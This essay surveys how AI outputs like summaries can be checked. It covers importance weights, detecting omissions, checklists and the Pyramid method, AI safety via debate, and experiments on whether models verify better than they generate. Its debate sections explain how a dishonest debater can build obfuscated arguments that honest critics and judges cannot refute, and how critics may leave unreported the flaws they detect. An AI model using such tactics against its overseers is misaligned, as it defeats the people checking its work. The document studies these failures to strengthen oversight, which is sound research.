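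The reply is right, and the same distinction applies to summaries. Choosing the two sentences that keep what matters most becomes a computational problem only after someone supplies the facts and the weights, so that the task is to find the two sentences with the highest total weight. Until then, it makes no sense to ask whether the problem is in NP. A formal proof wouldn't solve this. As the original comment points out, a shopper who received a proof that one refrigerator was best couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were correct.

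Maxime Peyrard's 2019 theory of importance in summarization shows how much there is to specify. In one version, the importance of a piece of content is proportional to

*d*ᵅ / *k*ᵝ,

where *d* is its share of the source, *k* is its share of what the reader already knows, and α and β control how much each of these counts. Suppose the cost takes up 4% of a report and 2% of the reader's existing knowledge, while the cracks take up 1% and 0.25%. If α and β are both 1, the cost scores 4/2 = 2 and the cracks score 1/0.25 = 4, so the cracks are twice as important. If α is 2, the cost scores 16/2 = 8 and the cracks still score 4, so the cost is twice as important. The source determines *d*, but someone has to supply *k*, α and β.

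### When the right answer depends on the reader

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides the context missing from a task like summarization into a resolvable part, which someone could supply, and a subjective part, which has no fixed value. It includes a theorem that if the subjective part affects the output, no deterministic checker can be right every time.

A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same source and summary. If one reader would accept the summary and another would reject it, that verdict is wrong for one of them. Letting the checker accept several summaries doesn't fix this, because which summaries are acceptable depends on the reader, and the checker is given only the source and the summary.

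As stated, though, the theorem doesn't quite follow. It assumes that people would write different answers, but its conclusion also requires that they disagree about which answers to accept. Two editors may write different summaries of the same report and each be happy with the other's. The subjective part then affects the output, but a checker that accepts both summaries is never wrong. Even with the added assumption, the theorem doesn't establish how often the checker would be wrong.

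Many disagreements about summaries can also be resolved. If a checker is told whether the footbridge summary is for the budget auditor or for someone who wants to cross the river, it can give the right verdict for that reader.

### Whether people can agree on what matters

The third premise is an empirical claim, and some of the best evidence on it comes from medicine. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models find omissions in such notes, which required knowing how serious each omission was.

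When two leading models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second test used different details and a different pair of models. But two clinicians who checked grades based on the rubric gave the same grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

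So people can sometimes create agreement on the weights by writing them down, but agreement doesn't make the weights right. The rubric also made the models' grades harsher, and a different rubric might have produced milder grades that were just as consistent.

### Noticing what is missing

Even when everyone agrees on what belongs in a text, a checker may not notice that something is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* tests this with answer keys. Each key lists words with a given meaning, according to the dictionary database WordNet. The researchers took 240 correct keys and made two flawed versions of each, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. They then asked models to repair the keys:

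| Model | Wrong words found | Missing words found | Words wrongly added to each correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found planted wrong words about six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also added far more words that didn't belong. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of those additions may have been correct.

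A second test removed that uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and an answer key meant to list every word that fits the rule. It caught 94% of the planted wrong words and 64% of the planted omissions, a much smaller difference. But it also removed something from 64% of the correct keys and added something to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong words and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction is harsh, since adding any word to a correct key is easier than finding the specific word missing from a flawed one.

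These figures are for answer keys, and the paper doesn't claim the same result for the model-written program tests it also studies. Summaries are easier to check in one respect, because a reviewer can find a missing fact by reading the source, whereas repairing a list of synonyms requires thinking of the missing word. But leaving a correct word out of a key meant to be complete is always an error, while a summary leaves out almost everything on purpose, so its reviewer also has to decide which omissions matter. The ratio of six or seven to one therefore can't be carried over to summaries.

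A more general argument in the paper does apply to summaries. Suppose a reviewer can tell instantly whether any given word belongs in the key. The reviewer can expose a wrong word with one check, but can't rule out an omission without testing every word outside the key, unless they know how many words belong or have some other guarantee that the key is complete. A reviewer who sees only a summary is in a similar position. They may be able to remove errors, which makes the summary more faithful, but it becomes no more adequate unless someone uses the freed space to add what was missing.

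*AbsenceBench* tests whether models notice omissions when given the complete original. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) took poems, number sequences and code changes, removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and asked models to compare the two versions and list what was missing. The task requires no judgment about importance, and a simple program could do it in time proportional to the length of the text.

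The best model at finding missing lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead, three models found them with an F1 of about 99% in poems and at least 86% in code changes. The inserted lines may have been easier to find partly because they came from the Harry Potter books and would stand out in a poem or a piece of code. But when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 83%. They suggest that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of a text, works poorly when there is nothing in the relevant place to attend to.

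If that is right, some of the difficulty comes from the models and has nothing to do with certificates. Comparing the two versions line by line is easy in theory. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

### Omissions in clinical notes

The study of clinical notes is closer to ordinary summarization, because the note rewords the consultation and the checker has only the transcript to compare it with. Fox and colleagues first repaired the notes to match a list of facts from the transcript. They then removed a fact from some copies and added or altered a claim in others. A language model scored each flawed copy and its repaired version separately, and the researchers counted how often the flawed copy got the lower score, with ties counting as half.

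The study tested eight versions of the judge, which differed in what it looked for, how it answered and how many times it was asked. When claims had been added or altered, the flawed note scored lower than the unflawed one 79% to 94% of the time. For omissions, it scored lower 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Judging one note at a time, as a hospital would have to, worked no better. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

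These judges answered without step-by-step reasoning. A judge from Google's Gemini family, whose reasoning can't be turned off, did somewhat better. In one version, it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and less than 4% of the complete ones, but it was still far better at spotting added or altered claims than omissions.

About a fifth of the omissions were also debatable, because the same fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The best of the eight versions of the judge did hardly better than chance on these, but it was right 69% of the time when no trace of the fact remained.

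People may not have the same weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the task and texts were different. But if omissions were harder to notice simply because they lack a certificate, the physicians should have had more trouble with them too.

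### Making parts of adequacy checkable

The most successful remedy in the clinical study was to ask a model whether each fact in the transcript was in the note. In one version, a program listed the facts and a model then checked each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. In the other version, a single prompt told a model to follow the same procedure, which caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Having a list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

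A *minimum-content checklist* works the same way, except that someone decides in advance what every summary of a certain kind must contain. A checker can then test whether anything essential is missing by looking for each item in the summary. They can point to the sentence that contains the item, or confirm that it is absent by reading the whole summary, which may be one page long. With a checklist, confirming an omission therefore takes less reading than confirming that a claim is unsupported, which can require reading all 300 pages of the source.

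The checklist may still be wrong. One written for new bridges might list the opening date, the cost and the number of users, and a summary could include all three without mentioning that the bridge is shut. A checklist also doesn't show whether the writer used the rest of the space well.

Another approach is to write questions that a reader should be able to answer, such as "Can I cross the bridge today?", and give them to someone who has read only the summary. This tests both whether the information is there and whether the reader can use it. A summary that reports "an adverse inspection outcome" might satisfy a checklist without making it clear to the reader that the bridge is closed. Some questions are easy to guess, so a careful test also puts them to people who haven't seen the summary, though the result still depends on the question writer's judgment of what matters.

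The *Pyramid method*, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, has several people summarize the same source and weights each fact by the number of them who include it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible for that many facts. Suppose four people write summaries, and all of them mention the closure, three the cracks, two the cost and one the number of users. A new summary with the closure and the cost totals 6. The best possible total for two facts is 7, so it scores 86%, and replacing the cost with the cracks would be a refuting witness.

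A summary can be checked against summaries of the same source written by four people, but only relative to what those four chose to include. If half of all suitable writers would mention a fact, there is a one in 16 chance that all four leave it out. People also have to write those four summaries first, which makes sense mainly when there are many summaries of the same source to check.

Relying on a single expert's summary takes less work but is riskier. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger of the two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. A checker who used the clinician's note as the answer key would give a summary no credit for including one of those facts.

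*Pairwise comparison* avoids explicit weights by asking a reader which of two summaries is better. If the reader prefers an alternative of the same length, that alternative is a refuting witness for that reader. A win for the original summary proves much less, because a summary that beats 50 others may lose to the next one. Researchers can train a model to predict these preferences, but the readers whose preferences it learns from may disagree with each other.

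With several readers, there may not even be a best summary to find. Suppose a town has room for one sentence about the bridge, and three people rank the options:

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | Closure | Cost | Number of users |
| Auditor | Cost | Number of users | Closure |
| Café owner | Number of users | Closure | Cost |

Two of the three readers prefer the sentence about the closure to the one about the cost, two prefer the cost to the number of users, and two prefer the number of users to the closure. Whichever sentence the town publishes, a majority would have preferred the same alternative. The town can end the cycle by deciding which reader the summary is for.

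## Critics and debaters as a substitute for certificates

No short certificate shows that a summary leaves out nothing important, or that nothing in a 300-page source overrides it. But anyone who doubts the summary can ask a critic to look for errors in it. If every error can be shown with a short piece of evidence, and a strong critic searches for such evidence and finds nothing, the summary probably has no errors.

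A critic's silence is stronger evidence that a summary is correct when the critic misses fewer errors. Suppose half of all summaries contain an error and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds 95% of errors, its silence lowers the chance of an error from 50% to about 5%. If it finds only 45%, the chance falls to about 35%.

In the footbridge example, the writer quotes paragraph 40 to show that the bridge can carry 400 people, and the critic replies with paragraph 260, which corrects the limit to 250 people. The judge rejects the claim after reading two paragraphs instead of all 300.

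An answer passes this kind of test if the judge recognises no critique of it as valid. Let *q* be the question, *x* an answer and *y* a critique, and let V be a polynomial-time judge that accepts *x* unless *y* is a valid critique of it. Then *q* has a good answer if

there is an *x* such that V(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts for every *y*.

NP problems need only the "there is", and coNP problems need only the "for every". Problems that combine the two make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes in which each level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every".

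### From demonstrations to debates

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using this ladder to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a model argue about a question, a person decides who wins, and the winner gets the reward. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describe the ladder by what people have to do at each level:

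| What people do | Form of the problem | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the answer | V(*q*) | P |
| Evaluate an answer | There is an *x* | NP |
| Evaluate a critique of an answer | There is an *x* such that for every *y* | Second level |
| Judge a debate whose number of moves can grow polynomially with the question | "There is" and "for every" alternate throughout | PSPACE |

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues point out that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when the debaters play perfectly.

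One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to state how many are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, her claim implies 36,962 in the upper half. That is two too many, so Bob challenges that half. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

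Extra moves also protect true claims. If the footbridge summary correctly gives the limit as 250, a dishonest critic can quote paragraph 40 against it, and the writer needs another move to reply with paragraph 260. Claims that something is the best can need extra moves too. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice recommending Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommending Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can win only by naming the best one at the start. But to compare Alaska with Bali, the judge may need to hear that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and then that an express service takes only two weeks. A critic can likewise attack an inadequate summary by offering a better one.

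The ladder analogy is loose in places. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Nobody has proved that the levels differ, and if P = NP they all collapse into P (though PSPACE might still be larger). For one summary of one report, "for every *y*" covers only a few hundred paragraphs, and a computer can read them all. The critic is useful because the judge has to read less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this saving by the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no question about *n* bits. It proves that for essentially every problem in PSPACE this number grows only as fast as log *n*, so doubling the length of the input adds a fixed number of bits.

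A critic's silence is good evidence only if the critic finds and reports the errors that exist and the judge can tell valid critiques from invalid ones. Irving and colleagues summarize this as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting.

### Errors that the critic cannot find

No short witness can show that a claim like the one about cyclists is unsupported, but in a debate the critic can challenge the writer to quote a supporting passage or lose. This works as long as the writer would quote such a passage if it existed, which is a fair assumption about a writer who knows the source and wants to win.

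Long arguments are harder. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's mistake, and he may not. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, whose factors are not public. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number.

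Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. They don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primality is much easier than factoring, but they worried that people could build such arguments in ordinary language. In their experiments, where people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could build one for every problem they studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. After ten such claims for a wrong answer, the chance that all ten are true is only about one in a thousand, but neither debater knows which are false.

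Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. One honest argument had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out, and an error in any one of many steps could have undermined it. A judge who checks a random step will always find it correct in the honest argument and almost always in an obfuscated one, so a critic's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random choices and make occasional errors. This leaves most of the higher complexity classes out of reach.

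*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) designs debates that an honest debater can win with limited computation. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, instead of focusing on just one part.

The 2025 protocol still zooms in on subclaims but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw where neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and she can't show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average with about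 as much computation as Alice uses.

An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. The protocol therefore rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, much as a cautious checker rejects harmless programs that contain loops. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error. The theorem doesn't establish whether the arguments people care about are stable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe, lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among its assumptions.

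*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right.

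The theory measures sensitivity by a number ρ, and Bob's chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level of the argument. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, an exhaustive check would cover 99³ (about 970,000) subclaims. If ρ is 4, Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim in a single debate is at least one in 4³ = 64, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose Alice. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgments and has no information about how people reach them.

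"This summary is faithful" is a very sensitive claim. One bad claim in 20 makes it false, which corresponds to a ρ of 20, and one overriding paragraph among 299 can undo a claim, which corresponds to a ρ of 299. A strict limit on sensitivity would rule out such arguments even when they are true. Sensitivity is less of a problem when the critic is a language model, because it can read the whole report instead of picking paragraphs at random. Obfuscation is a bigger threat to summaries that draw conclusions from long chains of evidence, where a critic can read every page and still not see which step is wrong.

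### Errors that the critic does not report

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and correctly predict that the summary has a flaw, without identifying it. That prediction is useful, but it doesn't give the judge a specific flaw to check.

A critic may also have no incentive to point out errors, particularly if it is a copy of the model that wrote the answer. Irving and colleagues address this by making debate a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. This gives the critic a reason to look for errors, but it also rewards any false objection that the judge believes.

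Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) found in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that when they told a model that a summary was unfaithful, it often gave correct reasons that it had otherwise missed. Their system therefore tells half of a group of models to start from the view that the summary is faithful and the other half from the view that it is not, whatever they would have concluded alone. The models argue for several rounds, and if they still disagree, other models decide. This exposed more errors than asking one model or letting several discuss the summary without assigned positions.

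### Critiques that the judge gets wrong

The argument for using critics depends on the assumption that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues found that people who compared two critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more than people who compared two answers. They also warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

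Sometimes both sides of a debate can be right because the summary is ambiguous. In one summary from the study by Koupaee and colleagues, the German chancellor Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article mentions Trump's position on climate but no comments from him on Brexit. The summary is unfaithful if it means that Trump commented on both, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after his comments and after Brexit. Koupaee and colleagues list 16 kinds of ambiguity and argue that an evaluator should identify such cases before deciding whether a summary is faithful.

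Judges also bring their own beliefs. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no argument from Bob will help, and they suggested using several judges or training them. Another remedy is to ask the judge a narrower question. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), where answers are too hard for the evaluators to assess as a whole, judges decide only whether a critic's specific, falsifiable claim is right, which also leaves less room for style to sway them.

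### What critiques added in 2022

Saunders and colleagues ran the first substantial test of these ideas on summaries. They trained OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a passage and to critique such summaries. One task was to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to a video game.

In the main experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some also saw eight critiques by the best model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The people with critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. The biggest increase was in missing information, so the critiques helped people check adequacy as well as faithfulness. People found flaws in 54% of the model-written summaries when working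 alone and in 78% when they had critiques.

The extra flaws might not have been real, since people can be persuaded to accept a bad critique. To test this, some writers put a hard-to-spot flaw in a summary and recorded it. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers judged a similar share of the flaws readers reported as valid, 73% without critiques and 71% with them.

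An earlier comparison measured the effect of the number of critiques:

| Help | Flaws found per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.3 |
| Four critiques | 1.06 | 5.8 |
| Eight critiques | 1.31 | 6.3 |

With help, people found more flaws in the same time, but they missed more than half of the planted ones. Finding none was therefore still weak evidence that a summary was sound.

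Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's critiques mention every flaw the model can detect. They had a model write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they asked the model directly whether each answer had flaws and kept the answer with the better verdict. In the second, they had the model critique both answers and kept the one whose critique was less serious, according to a person or a program that knew the truth. Both methods beat a random choice, except where a model couldn't do the task at all.

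Direct verdicts worked better than critiques on summaries and on 3-SAT, where the model has to satisfy a logical formula. Critiques worked better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

The 3-SAT result counts against the idea that short witnesses make errors easy to expose. A wrong answer to a 3-SAT problem always leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, and anyone can easily check that clause. Yet the models were better at detecting that an answer was wrong than at naming the clause. The results on addition and RACE also overstate how well critiques did compared with direct verdicts, because an outside check removed invalid critiques and nothing similar corrected the verdicts. On summaries, the advantage of direct verdicts was about the same in small and large models. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that even large models detect flaws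 that they don't put into words.

They also tried a two-move debate without people, in which a model had to tell an honest summary from a deliberately misleading one. The model generated several critiques of each summary and judged the summary by how helpful it rated the best critique. Its accuracy improved with more critiques but levelled off below that of direct verdicts, possibly because the model also rated nitpicking critiques as helpful.

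These results come from 2022 models trained only to imitate people's examples. The task was also easy enough for a person to do in about ten minutes, which left little room for help.

### Later experiments

Debate has worked best when the judge can't see the evidence. In a small experiment from 2018, Irving and colleagues had a program identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. The liar could pick misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, just as a writer who quotes accurately can mislead only by choosing which words to quote.

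Experiments on reading comprehension fit the same pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debates about a passage the judge couldn't read have beaten *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that debaters help mainly by finding the relevant text, which is much more useful for a 300-page source than for a short one.

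Two later studies had people judge factual claims before and after reading arguments by AI systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the claims were about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology, chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and also tested language models as judges. The figures are percentages of correct judgments:

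| Judge and topic | Arguments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| People, COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

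Debate helped people in both studies, but consultancy didn't. Still, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and about two in five judges chose the false side. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining models' verdicts reliably improved on their answers from before the debate. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

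Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results, based on programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. For one of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts backed by its own check fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% with a critic.

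In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that gap alone didn't predict whether a critic would help. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument didn't help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for prose, where the judge usually can't run a test to see whether the critic is right.

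## Measured gaps on tasks that have short certificates

If the theory of certificates can predict anything about language models, it should do so for Sudoku, map colouring and logical formulas, where anyone who knows the rules can check a finished solution quickly. But P ≠ NP doesn't imply that a language model will check a Sudoku better than it solves one. That prediction needs three more assumptions:

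1. A gap that exists for the hardest long inputs also exists for the small puzzles in an experiment.
2. A trained network checks about as well as a program that applies the rules.
3. A model that can check an answer will act on the result.

The puzzles in these experiments are often tiny. One formula in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which studies language models as checkers, has four variables, so it has only 16 possible settings. A Sudoku from the same study has 11 blank squares out of 81. A four-by-four Sudoku grid has only 288 correct fillings, so a program can solve any four-by-four puzzle by comparing the clues with each one. Such puzzles may still be harder for a language model to solve than to check, but P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect this.

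The checker V in the definition of NP is always correct, but a network has to learn to check from examples and may learn something that only resembles the rules. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes a puzzle in which a learner can provably acquire a sound checker. A farmer has to ferry several items across a river, and the learner doesn't know which items the farmer can't leave together. The learner can start by accepting only the crossings it knows to be legal. It then never approves an illegal solution, and each time it wrongly rejects a legal one, the correction teaches it at least one new legal crossing, so it makes at most as many mistakes as there are legal crossings. With three items, the farmer and the items can be on the two banks in 2⁴ = 16 ways, which leaves at most 16 × 15 = 240 crossings to learn. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to turn a language model into a checker like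 this.

Being able to check is also different from checking. Someone who can add up a restaurant bill may still pay it without looking.

### Sudoku, school mathematics and trivia

Song and colleagues measured how much models gain by filtering their own answers to 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Each model wrote 128 answers to each puzzle and then judged every answer, reasoning step by step both times. The researchers applied the verdicts themselves, so it didn't matter whether a model would have acted on them. Here are the results for the Qwen-2 family:

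| Parameters | Right before filtering | Gain from filtering, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to about 26%, but did not help the others. Across all the model families tested, only the largest models improved, including Llama 3.1 70B.

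The 7B model's answers included an average of two or three correct ones per puzzle. An ideal checker would have kept those and rejected the rest. Even with the 72B model as the checker, about three-quarters of the answers that passed the filter were wrong. Checking an answer only requires looking at the clues, four rows, four columns and four boxes.

On school mathematics, the 7B and 72B models both gained between two and five points, depending on how the researchers asked for the verdict. On 3,610 trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, although the 72B model answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues expected this because they think a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little. Other researchers dispute that explanation.

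The 72B model's gains follow the order that the certificate view predicts. The gain is large for Sudoku, small for mathematics, where the written working gives a checker something to follow, and close to zero for trivia, where the answer comes with no evidence. A model that already solves most of the mathematics problems also has less room to gain. The 7B model doesn't fit the prediction, because it gained on mathematics but not on Sudoku, which should be easier to check. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contains many examples of mathematics being checked but very few of Sudoku being checked. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it.

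They also had some models judge other models' answers. The gain was larger with a stronger checker and smaller with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot. With an ideal checker, it wouldn't matter how subtle the mistakes were.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4 in a loop. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in a separate query. It repeated this until it accepted a solution or reached 15 rounds, with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. In another version, a program that applied the rules exactly judged each solution and gave GPT-4 only a verdict of right or wrong.

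There were 100 problems of each kind. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The graphs to colour were small, and Blocksworld is about planning how to stack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same planning problems with the names disguised. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of GPT-4's verdicts in separate tests, where 50% is what guessing would score:

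| Task | Solved at first attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with a program checking | Balanced accuracy of GPT-4's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 84% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 49% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 83% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 51% |

GPT-4's own checking made the results worse on every task except Blocksworld, though the drops in the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld were small enough to be due to chance.

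GPT-4 did worst on graph colouring, although it is a textbook example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. It rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. Its verdicts were correct 72% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been correct 76% of the time. In the loop, it discarded correct answers and ended up with worse ones. Its criticisms often cited edges that weren't in the graph or got the colours wrong.

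In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted about one in ten wrong answers. If the mistakes are independent, a checker with this error rate has about an 80% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer in a loop that produces 15 of them.

Stechly and colleagues think people should have expected this. In their view, if a language model does approximate retrieval, reproducing patterns similar to those in its training text, then the complexity of a task should have little effect on its performance. The model would check well when it had seen many similar checks, regardless of how easy the check is in theory.

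The two versions of Blocksworld are good evidence for this. A checker that applied the rules would do equally well on both, since only the names differ, but GPT-4 rejected 15% of the valid plans in one and 97% in the other. Song and colleagues explain the Sudoku results similarly. But familiarity can't fully explain the gap if checking and generating are equally familiar and one of them works better, as seems to have happened in ordinary Blocksworld. The claim is also limited to models that haven't learned to apply the rules, since complexity becomes relevant again for a model that has.

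On the colouring problems, the program's explanations of what was wrong mattered less than its reliability. When the researchers gave no feedback and repeated the same question up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer, GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems, slightly more than with feedback. In Blocksworld, however, pointing out the first mistake in each plan raised the success rate from 60% to 87%.

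GPT-4 is several generations old and didn't do the long reasoning that newer models do before answering. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested current reasoning models in a setup close to the external-checker version, using 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of the puzzles in a single attempt and 30% when it could have a program check its work along the way. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, went from 20.2% to 56%. Some of these gains may come from having more time, since a typical checked attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes. Newer models therefore still gain from an exact checker, but the checker here was also a program, so the results don't show how well a reasoning model would do the checking.

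### Training a network to check

A network can learn this kind of check through training. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of proposed round trips through every point of a graph, with one valid trip in each pair. The trained model ranked the valid trip higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but it couldn't generate a single valid trip, even for the graphs it had trained on.

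This looks like a perfect illustration of P versus NP, but the way the model ranks trips explains much of it. Its score for an answer *y* to a question *x* is

β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)),

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives to the answer before and after training, and β is a positive constant. Only the ratio matters. Suppose training raises the probability of every valid trip from one in a trillion to two in a trillion and makes no invalid trip more likely. The model now ranks every valid trip above every invalid one, but it will still almost never write a valid one. The paper proves that a model can rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if the total probability of right answers grows by no more than a factor of *e*^(δ/β).

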